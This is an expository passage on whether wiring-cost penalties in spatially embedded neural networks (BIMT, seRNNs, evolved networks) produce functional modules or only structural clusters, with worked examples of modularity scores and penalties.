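# Modules in spatially embedded neural networks: functional units or structural clusters?

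## What structural and functional modules are

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. If a researcher gives the units positions in space and penalises long connections during training, the units tend to form clusters, with strong connections inside each cluster and weak ones to the rest of the network. Drawn on a page, such a network looks like a diagram of a machine with separate parts. Does each cluster have its own job in how the network works, or are the clusters only a pattern in the wiring?

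The first reading has practical appeal because a network may become much easier to interpret if it decomposes into smaller modules, as Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) argue in *Seeing is Believing*. Neuroscience also gives a reason to expect modules to have functions. According to Betzel (2020), in *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution*, the near autonomy of a brain network's modules lets them develop specialised functions and confines the effects of damage to the module where it began. Both arguments concern what modules do, but a map of the connections shows only how units connect, so a module's function must be inferred from it.

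### Units, weights and positions

Each unit holds a number, its activity. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and activity passes from each layer to the next. In a recurrent network, the units also feed into one another, so activity at one moment depends on activity the moment before, and the network can hold information over time. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Researchers often add a penalty to the loss, such as the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights and pushes weights that contribute little towards zero.

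This description does not give units a location. If two units in a fully connected layer swap positions and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. This property is called permutation symmetry, and *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits its observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves it in one line, using the fact that a layer's output is a sum with one term per unit, which does not depend on the order of the terms.

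Recurrent networks have the same symmetry. Write the activity at time t as

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b), with output y(t) = V h(t),

where W holds the recurrent weights, U the input weights, b a constant for each unit and V the output weights. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Replace W by PWPᵀ, U by PU, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ, and reorder the starting activity in the same way. The activity becomes Ph(t), the old numbers in a new order, and the output is VPᵀPh(t) = Vh(t), as before.

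The L1 penalty does not change either, because it sums the same weights. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry helps to explain why ordinary artificial networks are less modular than brains. A biological connection has to cross a distance, which uses energy, takes up volume and causes delay. The usual loss and penalties do not depend on how units are arranged, so neighbouring units in a drawing of an ordinary layer need not be any more related than units at opposite ends.

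In the method of Liu and colleagues, the penalty depends on the units' positions. Every unit has a place in a two- or three-dimensional space, so every connection has a length. The loss gains a term called the wiring cost, which is the sum of length times absolute weight over all connections. Suppose unit A sits at position 1 on a line and has a connection of weight 0.5 to unit C at position 9, while unit B, at position 2, has no connection to A. The connection from A to C adds 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the wiring cost. If B and C trade places, it adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the network's outputs stay the same. Liu and colleagues make such swaps during training whenever a swap lowers the total wiring cost. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes how the spatially embedded recurrent neural network, or seRNN, puts its units on a regular three-dimensional grid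 and measures straight-line distances between them. The seRNN's penalty also weighs each connection by communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between two units along all paths.

Both methods use the positions only to compute the penalty. The length of a connection does not affect how long a signal takes to travel it, and deleting the coordinates after training would not change how the network runs.

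Closeness in space is therefore separate from strength of connection. A structural module is a group of units more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network, wherever they are positioned. An ordinary network may contain structural modules that go unnoticed because the numbering scatters their members across the layer. Swapping units can bring these members together in the drawing, but it only relabels the units, and creating a module requires changing the weights. A measure of structural modularity should therefore depend only on the weights.

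### Measuring structural modules

The usual measure is Newman's modularity score, Q, which the survey *Community detection in graphs* (2009) calls "by far the most used and best known quality function". Q treats the network as a graph, a set of nodes with edges between pairs of them, and scores a proposed division of the nodes into groups.

One might simply count the edges that fall inside groups. But a single group that contains every node would then get a perfect score, as Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out, and such a division is no division at all. The remedy is to subtract what chance would give. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), puts the idea this way: a good division has fewer edges between groups than one would expect, which is a stronger demand than having few. Q is the share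 of edges inside groups, minus the share that would fall inside the same groups if the edges joined nodes at random while every node kept its degree, the number of edges attached to it. In the form that Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004), gave it,

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²).

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all edges with both ends in group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all edge ends that lie in group i. If edges paired their ends at random, each end would land in group i with probability aᵢ, and both ends with probability aᵢ². An equivalent form runs over pairs of nodes:

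Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ).

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the degree of node i, m is the number of edges, and δ is 1 if the two nodes belong to the same group and 0 otherwise.

Two triangles joined by one edge form a graph with 6 nodes and 7 edges. If each triangle is a group, 6 of the 7 edges lie inside groups. The 7 edges have 14 ends, 7 in each triangle, so aᵢ is 1/2 for both groups and the expected share is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This gives Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. If a node at one end of the joining edge is instead moved into the other triangle's group, the groups have two and four nodes, and only 5 edges lie inside groups. The expected share rises to (4/14)² + (10/14)² ≈ 0.59 and Q is about 0.12, so the visually obvious division into triangles scores highest of the three.

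A Q of 0 means that the division does no better than chance, and Q can never exceed 1. Newman and Girvan report that networks with community structure typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7. The maximum depends on the number of groups. With g groups of equal size it is 1 − 1/g, so the two triangles score 0.36 out of a possible 0.5. The formula needs a small adaptation for trained networks, because their connections have strengths and directions. Sums of absolute weights can replace edge counts, and there is a version of Q for directed graphs. Even then, a high Q describes only the wiring, and sparse or short-range connections may produce one by themselves.

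Q scores a given division, so an algorithm has to search for the best one. Six nodes can be grouped in 203 ways, and for a hundred nodes the number of groupings has 116 digits, so checking them all is impractical for all but small networks. Amer and Maul note that the problem is NP-complete, which means in practice that no known method finds the best grouping of every large network in reasonable time. Algorithms therefore look for a good grouping. Newman builds a matrix of the differences between actual and expected edges, takes its leading eigenvector (the one with the largest eigenvalue) and puts nodes with positive entries in one group and the rest in the other. He then moves single nodes between the groups wherever that raises Q, and repeats the procedure within each group until no further split raises Q. The method can also leave a network undivided, which is useful when the question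 is whether modules exist.

The Louvain method, a faster heuristic, has become one of the most popular, according to *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023). In the experiments in *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018), however, up to 25% of the groups it found were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected, meaning that some members had no path to others within the group. The same paper introduces the Leiden algorithm, which guarantees connected groups. The modules reported for a trained network therefore depend partly on the algorithm used to find them.

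### What makes a module functional

One can compute Q without reference to any task, even for a network that has never received an input. To call a cluster a working part, one has to say something about what it contributes. Researchers use the word "functional" in two senses, which can make such claims ambiguous.

In brain imaging, as Betzel explains, structural connectivity means physical pathways, and functional connectivity means statistical dependence between activities, nearly always measured as a correlation. Some work on artificial networks follows this usage. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calls Q structural modularity when it is computed from the recurrent weights, and functional modularity when it is computed from the correlations between units' activities. But units with correlated activities don't necessarily perform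 the same function. For example, two units may be correlated because they receive the same input, even though only one of them affects the output.

The functional sense of "module" is the stricter one, and the one that matters to an interpreter. A functional module is a group of units that does a distinct part of the network's work and can be damaged without harming the other parts. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) defines it by four criteria adapted from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor listed nine features of mental modules. He considered a system modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree, with some features weighing more than others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

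Suppose a recurrent network has learned two tasks, remembering a position through a delay and reporting the stronger of two signals, and a researcher suspects that one cluster does the remembering.

The cluster should carry out a sub-function of the larger task. To test this, Béna and Goodman freeze the trained network and train a separate small network, called a probe, to read a given piece of information from one module's activity alone. In the example, a probe should be able to recover the remembered position from the suspected cluster, but not which signal was stronger. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the cluster, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

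Domain specificity, the second criterion, requires that the cluster respond to and operate on only certain kinds of input. Researchers test for it by varying one input, holding the others fixed and recording how the cluster's activity changes. This evidence is correlational, and Béna and Goodman illustrate its limits with Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson's example of an image of a car's speedometer, which shows the car's speed but little about what makes it move.

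Testing for separate modifiability requires an intervention. If a cluster is a module in this sense, impairing it should not affect the work of the others, so the researcher silences the cluster and measures what the network can no longer do. This lesion test is modelled on neurology, where some brain lesions leave a person unable to recognise faces but otherwise cognitively normal. A convincing case needs one lesion that harms memory and spares the comparison task, and another that does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes this double dissociation as the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience, and selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond more to one task than to another, as a proxy for it.

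The last criterion is information encapsulation, which means that a module should have restricted access to information outside its own state. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example, two equal lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them, because the viewer's knowledge does not reach the system that judges length. Béna and Goodman give this criterion no metric of its own, but a natural test is to cut the connections into a cluster from the rest of the network, leave its inputs in place, and see whether it still performs its function. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an input. Fodor's definition allows a module to use its inputs freely but not information stored elsewhere, and in a recurrent network a signal from a neighbouring cluster could be either.

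A cluster can meet some of these criteria and fail others. If two clusters both store the remembered position, each will pass the probe and recording tests, but a lesion to either one may not impair the network's performance. Structural modularity bears most directly on encapsulation, since sparse connections limit how much information can enter a cluster, but they do not determine what the cluster does with that information. If two clusters of equal size have the same inputs and no connections between them, Q is at its two-group ceiling of 0.5, yet both may have learned the same job. A structural module therefore need not be a functional one, and whether the two coincide in a given network has to be tested.

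Researchers give three answers to the question of whether structural clusters are functional units. Liu and colleagues find that a wiring cost can produce clusters with identifiable functions. For example, a network that had to compute two unrelated formulas split into two separate halves, one for each formula. Béna and Goodman hold that structural modules do not generally specialise, even when the designer builds them in, and that specialisation depends on separable sub-tasks and tight limits on resources. Saha and colleagues hold that functions can be separable in a network where no unit is specialised, because each function may occupy its own subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity that can involve every unit.

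## How a cost on wiring reshapes a network during training

At each step, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. A penalty in the loss therefore influences these adjustments alongside the task, and the final wiring depends on which weights the penalty affects most strongly.

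### A price on length

With a plain L1 penalty, the training loss is

loss = task loss + λ Σ |w|,

where the sum runs over all weights and λ sets the strength. The slope of |w| is 1 for every positive weight and −1 for every negative one, so the penalty pulls all weights towards zero with the same force, λ, however small they already are. A weight that the task does not need shrinks steadily until it vanishes. A weight that the task does need settles where the two pulls balance.

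The wiring cost multiplies each term by the connection's length d, so the pull becomes λd. Suppose two connections, of length 1 and length 5, both have a weight of 0.5, and the penalty reduces each weight by 0.001 per unit of length at each step. If the task needs neither connection, the short one reaches zero after 500 steps and the long one after 100. Now suppose the task uses both equally, and the task loss rises by ½(w − 0.5)² as either weight w moves away from 0.5. The total loss is then lowest at w = 0.5 − λd, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, the short connection settles at 0.4 and the long one at zero. A long connection survives only if losing it would raise the task loss by more than the penalty for keeping it.

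Liu and colleagues use this penalty in their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). In a layered network, the units of each layer stand in a row, and the rows lie a fixed gap apart. The length of a connection is the gap plus the sideways distance between its ends. The wiring penalty therefore has two parts, the gap times Σ|w|, which is an L1 penalty, and a second sum that penalizes sideways distance. If the rows had no width, only the L1 part would remain. For networks that learned formulas, the rows were 2 wide and 0.1 apart, so a connection across the full width was penalized 21 times as much as a vertical one of the same weight. For a network that learned to add numbers modulo 59, the gap was 0.5 and the ratio was only 5.

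The strength of the penalty, λ, also varies over training. In the formula experiments it is 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. Liu and colleagues used the same settings on a toy task, sorting points into two interlocking crescents. For the first 1,000 steps the network mainly fitted the data and became only slightly sparser. By step 3,000 it was much sparser but still used both of its outputs, one for each class. It then lost its useful connections to one of them, since one output is enough to tell two classes apart, and finished with six useful hidden units.

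*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a recurrent network with 400 hidden units on a 20 × 20 grid. The L1 penalty covers all weights and biases, while the distance term, A Σ d|w|, where A sets the strength, covers only the connections between hidden units. A hidden unit's position therefore matters only through its links to other hidden units.

Other penalties tie a network to space more loosely. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026) uses a penalty that falls as recurrent weights become more correlated with closeness in the cortex. This favours an overall pattern without penalising connections individually. Topographic networks usually have a penalty on activity instead of wiring, so that neighbouring units respond similarly.

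### Moving units as well as weights

Gradient descent changes weights continuously, so a network trained with a distance penalty can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change raises the total loss even though a better arrangement exists. Suppose a unit at the left end of a layer computes something used by an output at the right end. Moving that computation to an idle unit near the output would reduce the distance penalty without changing the task loss. But gradient descent would have to fade out the first unit while building up the second. Because units are nonlinear, two half-strength copies do not generally add up to the original, so the task loss rises during the transition and pushes the weights back.

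Swapping two units gets past this obstacle in a single move because it leaves the task loss unchanged. A layer of 100 units has more possible orders than any computer could check, so Liu and colleagues consider only some of the swaps. They score each unit by the sum of its absolute incoming and outgoing weights and keep the k units with the highest scores. For each of these, they compute how the wiring cost would change if it traded places with each other unit in its layer, then make the swap that lowers the cost most, if any does. In the formula experiments, k is 6, which gives about 600 candidate swaps for a layer of 100 units, and the procedure runs every 200 steps.

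A swap affects the weights only later. The connections it shortened are now penalized less and are more likely to survive, while those it lengthened shrink faster. Without a distance term in the loss, swapping should only make the network diagram neater.

Liu and colleagues compared the effects of L1, the distance term and swapping on a small regression task, training a network with two hidden layers to output x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. Adding either the distance term or swapping made the network easier to read, as judged by eye, and adding both gave the simplest circuit, with two parallel modules. The test loss of this circuit was slightly higher than that of an unpenalised network and lower than that of the L1 network. When they deleted the smallest weights, the network trained with L1 and distance alone held up as well as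 the one that also used swaps, and both did better than plain L1. On this task, the distance term therefore accounts for the more efficient wiring, while swapping mainly makes the network easier to read.

The final wiring also depends on chance. In the modular addition task, adding noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁶ to the starting weights changed the connections in the later layers considerably, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. Liu and colleagues suspect that training passes many branching points, where a tiny difference leads to a different solution. If so, a drawing of a trained network shows only one of the many wirings the same penalty can produce.

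### Charging for communication

A penalty on length alone takes no account of the routes that a connection provides. Cutting a long connection may save wire and also remove the only path between two groups of units. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, therefore introduced a penalty with a further factor. Their networks, the seRNNs, minimise

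task loss + λ Σᵢⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| Dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where W holds the recurrent weights, D the distances between units and C their communicability. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* gives the purpose of the product as a structure that is economical in space and still communicates efficiently.

Communicability comes from the weights themselves:

C = exp(S^(−1/2) |W| S^(−1/2)).

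S is a diagonal matrix that holds each unit's strength, the sum of the absolute weights on its connections. Multiplying by S^(−1/2) on both sides divides each weight by the square root of the product of its two units' strengths, which keeps a few very strong units from dominating. The exponential of the resulting matrix M is I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of M² adds up all two-step routes between a pair of units, each entry of M³ adds up all three-step routes, and so on. Longer routes count for less because their terms have larger divisors.

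In a chain of three units, A–B–C, where both connections have weight 1, the strengths are 1, 2 and 1, so each normalised weight is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Between neighbours A and B, the direct step contributes 0.71, the three-step routes (such as A–B–C–B) contribute 0.12, and longer routes add a little more, for a total of about 0.83. A and C have no direct connection, but their two-step route through B contributes 0.25 and the four-step routes contribute 0.02, for a total of about 0.27. If neighbours are a distance of 1 apart, each connection in the chain therefore adds 0.83 to the penalty. A and C add nothing as a pair, because the weight between them is zero.

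When this product is minimised, the communicability factor favours spreading weight over several partners, while the distance factor favours concentrating it on close ones. Comparing the chain with two other arrangements of unit weights shows the effect of communicability. In an isolated pair, the two units have a communicability of about 1.18, because each has all its strength in one connection. In a triangle, each linked pair has only about 0.70, because every unit divides its strength between two partners. For the same total weight of 2, and with all lengths equal to 1, two isolated pairs add 2.35 to the penalty, a chain adds 1.66 and a triangle adds 1.41.

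The factor also affects new connections. A very small new weight between A and C would be penalised at a rate of 0.27 per unit of weight and length, a third of the rate between neighbours. If no route connects two units, their communicability is zero, so the penalty on a new connection between them starts at zero. The penalty is therefore mild on weak links between groups that hardly communicate and severe on strong links between units that already communicate well, which is how it could reduce wiring while preserving communication.

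However, the loss penalizes communicability, so a network that communicated less could have a lower penalty. Only the task loss maintains communication, and only as much as the task needs. We therefore have to measure after training whether an seRNN communicates efficiently. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* also describes a version with a target for communicability. Its penalty measures how far the distribution of communicability in the network is from the distribution in cortical data, so communicability can be too low as well as too high.

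### Separating distance from communicability

An seRNN differs from a network with a plain L1 penalty in two ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference causes the result. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024), Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, including Achterberg and Akarca, trained networks with four penalties.

| Network | Penalty | Price of a connection depends on |
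|---|---|---|
| L1 | Σ \|W\| | weight |
| Space only | Σ \|W ⊙ D\| | weight and length |
| Communicability only | Σ \|W ⊙ C\| | weight and communicability |
| seRNN | Σ \|W ⊙ D ⊙ C\| | all three |

The symbol ⊙ means that the matrices are multiplied entry by entry. Every network had 100 recurrent units on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. Half of the study used rate networks, whose units hold continuous activities. In their task, a goal appeared in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps and disappeared for 10, and the network then had 20 steps to choose whichever of two options was closer to the goal. The other half used spiking networks, whose units accumulate input, leak some of it away and send a brief pulse on reaching a threshold. Their task was to classify spoken digits in English and German into 20 classes. For each penalty, Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 rate networks and 100 spiking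 networks with gradually increasing penalty strength. They report the networks that exceeded 90% accuracy on the goal task or 45% on the digit task, where chance is 5%.

Besides Q, they measured the Shannon entropy of the weights. If p is each weight's share of the total, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, apart from a constant factor. If four connections have equal shares, the sum is 2 bits. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is about 1.36 bits. Low entropy means a few connections hold most of the weight.

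In both kinds of network, seRNNs ended with a higher Q and a lower entropy than L1 networks. Among seRNNs, the more modular networks had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. So L1 networks can also become modular, in many different ways, while the spatial penalty narrows the range of wirings. Connection length explains part of this. In seRNNs, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight was −0.43 halfway through the ten rounds of training and −0.28 at the end. L1 networks had no such relation.

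Results for the separate penalties, reported mainly in the supplement, help show which term causes the effect. Networks with the space-only penalty had the lowest weight entropy of all four groups, so distance concentrates the weights and the communicability factor, if anything, works the other way. The arithmetic of pairs, chains and triangles would suggest the same. Sheeran and colleagues also found that seRNNs concentrate their communicability on a few connections, but this need not come from the communicability term. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports lower communicability entropy in spiking networks that had only a distance penalty. These networks also learn the positions of their units, and distance sets signal delay, so they differ from seRNNs in more than the penalty.

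The remaining measures concern dynamics. An eigenvector of the recurrent weight matrix is a pattern of activity that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Without inputs or nonlinearity, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 takes about seven steps to halve, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 takes a single step. Complex eigenvalues produce oscillations. Sheeran and colleagues recorded the largest eigenvalue and the spectral entropy, which is high when the eigenvalues are of similar size.

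The seRNNs had smaller leading eigenvalues and higher spectral entropy than the L1 networks, in both the rate and the spiking versions. As the penalty grew stronger, their eigenvalues also moved onto the real axis, which means less oscillation. Sheeran and colleagues suggest that this happens because the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i, so the weights become symmetric. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an L1 penalty also penalizes both directions equally, and equal penalties do not force the two weights to be equal or even to have the same sign. Comparing each weight from i to j with the weight from j to i would test the explanation.

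### Cheap wiring against short routes

A network with only short connections has a low wiring cost, but signals need many steps to cross it. In a circle of 100 units, each linked to the two nearest on either side, a signal takes 13 steps on average to travel from one unit to another and 25 to reach the opposite side. Adding one link straight across the circle, 32 times as long as a link between adjacent units, raises the total wiring cost by about a tenth if all weights are equal. It cuts the average route to about 10 steps, because many pairs besides the two it joins can use it. A second long link near the first would add as much wiring cost but shorten few further routes.

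Networks with this mixture are called small-world networks. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* (2012) describes them as mostly regular, short-range networks in which a small percentage of long connections reduces the average path length. Researchers measure small-worldness using the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a unit's partners that are linked to each other, and the path length, which is the average number of steps between units. They divide each by its value in a random network with the same number of links. The usual index is the clustering ratio divided by the path-length ratio, and a value above 1 counts as small-world.

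The index can be misleading in a spatial network because local wiring can produce a high score through clustering alone. The circle without any long links has a clustering coefficient of 0.5, against about 0.04 in a random network with as many links, and a path length of 13, against about 3.3. Its index is therefore about 12.4 divided by 3.9, or a little over 3, although it has no shortcuts and its routes are about four times as long as those in the random network. Achterberg and colleagues report that their networks became modular and small-world, but readers need the path length to tell whether communication stayed fast.

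Raw wiring cost falls whenever a network's weights shrink, regardless of where they are, so it doesn't isolate how the weights are arranged. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* instead uses a score that places the network's actual cost between the lowest and highest costs possible with the same trained weights. These limits come from reassigning the weights among the available connections. The cost is lowest when the largest weights are on the shortest connections and highest when they are on the longest.

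Some long connections do survive in practice. In *Growing Brains*, the weights fall quickly with distance, but fairly strong connections form a second peak at a length of about 0.6 on a unit square. Liu and colleagues think that these probably link different modules. Their survival is less surprising given the settings. With A = 1, the penalty per unit of weight is 1 + d, or 1.6 for these connections and 1.05 for adjacent units, so a long connection needs to be only about one and a half times as useful per unit of weight as a short one. Their survival also doesn't prove that the network needs them for its 20 cognitive tasks, because Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) had shown in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* that a pool of units, each connected only to itself, can solve the same set.

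Wiring cost also explains the structure of some real nervous systems better than others. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* (2013) reports that networks rebuilt under a wiring cost had modules that largely overlapped with spatial clusters. For the macaque cortex, the mismatches lay near the border between two clusters. For the worm *C. elegans*, wiring cost alone did not reproduce the strong modularity of the real network. According to the paper, wiring cost and short paths most likely shape the worm's modules together.

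### Fixing the connections in advance

A penalty on long connections still lets useful ones survive, but Khona and colleagues rule them out before training begins. They place the units of a recurrent network on a flat grid and choose a radius d. After every training step, they multiply the weight matrix, entry by entry, by a fixed mask that is 1 for pairs within the radius and 0 for all others. The mask doesn't penalize length within the radius, but it prevents any longer connection from forming, however much it would help with the task.

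Because the easier set of 20 tasks does not require units to communicate, Khona and colleagues built a harder set of 84, which adds the timing of intervals and the production of sequences. Pools of self-connected units could not get above 50% accuracy on it. A masked network of 2,500 units, which allowed only connections within a radius of 10 grid steps (about 13% of all connections), scored 0.815 after 10,000 training steps. A fully connected network of the same size scored 0.71, and the best of four networks with L1 penalties scored 0.73. The masked network lost its advantage when the radius was too small, so the tasks needed connections of some length.

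These results give little evidence that locality itself helps. Random masks that gave each unit the same number of incoming connections performed almost as well as local ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from having fewer weights to train. Khona and colleagues suspect that the small remaining difference arises because a very sparse random network may split into disconnected pieces.

They also directly tested the trade-off with communication speed. They replaced some local connections with random ones, keeping the total number fixed, to create small-world networks that lie between the purely local and purely random extremes. The mixture made no significant difference after 1,000 training steps, and the purely local network was slightly ahead after 2,000. Shorter routes therefore brought no benefit on these tasks, at least early in training, which suggests that a penalty that protects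 communication should matter only where the task requires signals to travel far.

Rewiring is an intermediate approach between a penalty and a fixed mask, since it limits the number of connections but lets training change where they are. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) adds control of wiring cost to three existing rewiring algorithms and tests them in four types of recurrent network. Each network has 131 recurrent units at random positions on a circle and fewer than 10% of the possible connections between them. Sparsity is set beforehand, as with a mask, and the wiring cost affects only which connections are used. In BIMT and seRNNs, by contrast, a stronger penalty makes the network both sparser and more local, so an increase in Q may come from either change.

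## The view that spatial training produces functional parts

Units that perform a function together have to exchange signals through connections. Spatial training penalizes strong connections more the longer they are. It should therefore bring units that exchange many signals close together, so units in the same spatial cluster should share a function.

Suppose four units are in a row. Units A1 and A2 work on one task, and units B1 and B2 work on another. A connection of weight 1 joins the two units in each pair. In the order A1, B1, A2, B2, both connections have length 2, so the wiring penalty is 4. In the order A1, A2, B1, B2, both have length 1, so the penalty is 2. The task loss is the same in both orders, so the penalty favours the second, although nobody specified which units belong together.

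By this reasoning, units that share a function end up close together, but someone interpreting a trained network has to infer shared function from closeness. That inference is reliable only if units seldom become neighbours for other reasons. A unit may sit near an input whose position the designer fixed, or it may relay signals between two groups without belonging to either. How well the inference holds has to be tested empirically, and the evidence comes from networks of a couple of dozen to a few hundred units.

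### Splitting "what" from "where"

Clune, Mouret and Lipson, in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), trace the idea that economical wiring might produce modules as a side effect to the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. Jacobs and Jordan tested it in simulated networks that learn, in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992). Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi report in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (2000) that the task was to recognise both what an object is and where it is. Brains use separate pathways for the two, ventral for identity and dorsal for location.

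Rueckl and colleagues had already studied a simple version of this task. One of nine objects appears in one of nine positions on a 5 × 5 grid. Nine output units indicate which object it is, and nine others indicate its position. The network learned much better when 14 of its 18 hidden units fed only the identity outputs and the other 4 fed only the position outputs than when all 18 fed both. Di Ferdinando and colleagues explain the difference by interference. If one weight affects both answers, the identity task may require it to rise while the position task requires it to fall. Dividing the hidden units prevents this conflict in the weights between the hidden units and the outputs.

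Rueckl and colleagues had imposed this division by hand. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto had several ready-made networks compete to learn the training examples, so that different networks took over different tasks. Jacobs and Jordan's 1992 model replaced this competition with a bias towards short connections. They report that systems with this bias tended to decompose tasks into subtasks and to decouple the dynamics of recurrent subsystems. Individual units also came to receive input from, and send output to, small local regions. According to Clune and colleagues, the networks were more modular when learning minimised connection length as well as error. In a 1999 review, Jacobs listed the idea among three leading hypotheses about how specialised modules develop. Under this hypothesis, learning stabilises some connections and eliminates others, and connections between nearby neurons stabilise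 more easily.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues object that Jacobs and Jordan fixed the positions of the units in a way that made separate modules likely. If the identity outputs are at one end of a network and the position outputs are at the other, a preference for short connections will assign most hidden units to whichever outputs are closer, so the split comes partly from the designer's layout. Clune and colleagues also report that a later study did not replicate the result with other learning algorithms.

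Di Ferdinando and colleagues got a similar split without any distances. They used an evolutionary algorithm to select whether each hidden unit fed the identity outputs, the position outputs or both, and trained each network's weights by gradient descent. The evolved networks had on average 12.2 hidden units for identity, 4.7 for position and only 1.1 for both, and nearly solved the task. A division of labour can therefore be useful even without a penalty on connection length, at least when the evolutionary algorithm can assign hidden units to a single task directly.

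### Evolving networks that pay for connections

Clune and colleagues selected whole networks over generations, without any learning. Their main task uses a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects, and the network has to decide whether both sides contain one. A natural solution is to judge each side separately and combine the results. The networks were feedforward, with three hidden layers of at most 8, 4 and 2 units.

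In one condition, a network's chance of leaving offspring depended only on its accuracy over all 256 possible patterns. In the other, it also depended on a connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Before computing this cost, Clune and colleagues moved the hidden units to the positions that minimized it. The cost influenced selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy remained the stronger pressure. They ran each condition 50 times, evolving 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations in each run.

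| Measure | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| A pair of units that solves the two sides perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

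For the second row, Clune and colleagues divided each network into the two groups with the highest Q and checked whether the left inputs fell into one group and the right inputs into the other. This test shows that the wiring follows the task's division, but it doesn't use the units' activity. The third row, which does use activity, gives the number of runs in which one unit output the correct answer for the left side on every pattern and another did the same for the right. These answers are the intermediate results that a modular solution needs.

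The last two rows come closest to a test of what the parts do. When the question changes from "both sides" to "either side", a network can keep its two detectors and change only how it combines their outputs. Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted about twenty times faster, as one would expect if they contained reusable detectors. However, they also had fewer units and connections, which left evolution fewer settings to search and may explain some of the speed.

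Clune and colleagues also asked why selection for accuracy alone does not produce modules. They searched for the most accurate network at every combination of connection cost and modularity (Q), and found perfectly accurate networks at almost all of them. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not favour modular networks. Among the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection costs, Q rose as cost fell, so adding selection for low cost does favour modular networks.

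Another experiment bears on the kind of objection that Di Ferdinando and colleagues had raised. Clune and colleagues shuffled the inputs at the start of each run, so that the left and right pixels were no longer separated. The median Q was still 0.35, not significantly lower than with the original order. Results were also similar when they counted connections instead of measuring their length. This makes the finding more general, but it weakens the case for space in particular, because a pressure to have few connections was enough, whatever their length.

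In another control, networks had to decide whether any four pixels were on, a problem without separate parts because it requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost raised Q here too, although less than on the two-sided task. Some of the structure that a connection cost produces therefore matches no sub-task. On a problem made of five independent puzzles, networks with a connection cost developed separate modules in nearly every run, and networks without it almost never did. Wiring matched function best where the task divided into independent parts.

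### Circuits small enough to read

With BIMT, Liu and colleagues penalized connections in networks trained by gradient descent and made stronger claims about what one can learn from the finished wiring. Their simplest demonstrations use formulas whose structure they already knew, so they could check the network against the right answer.

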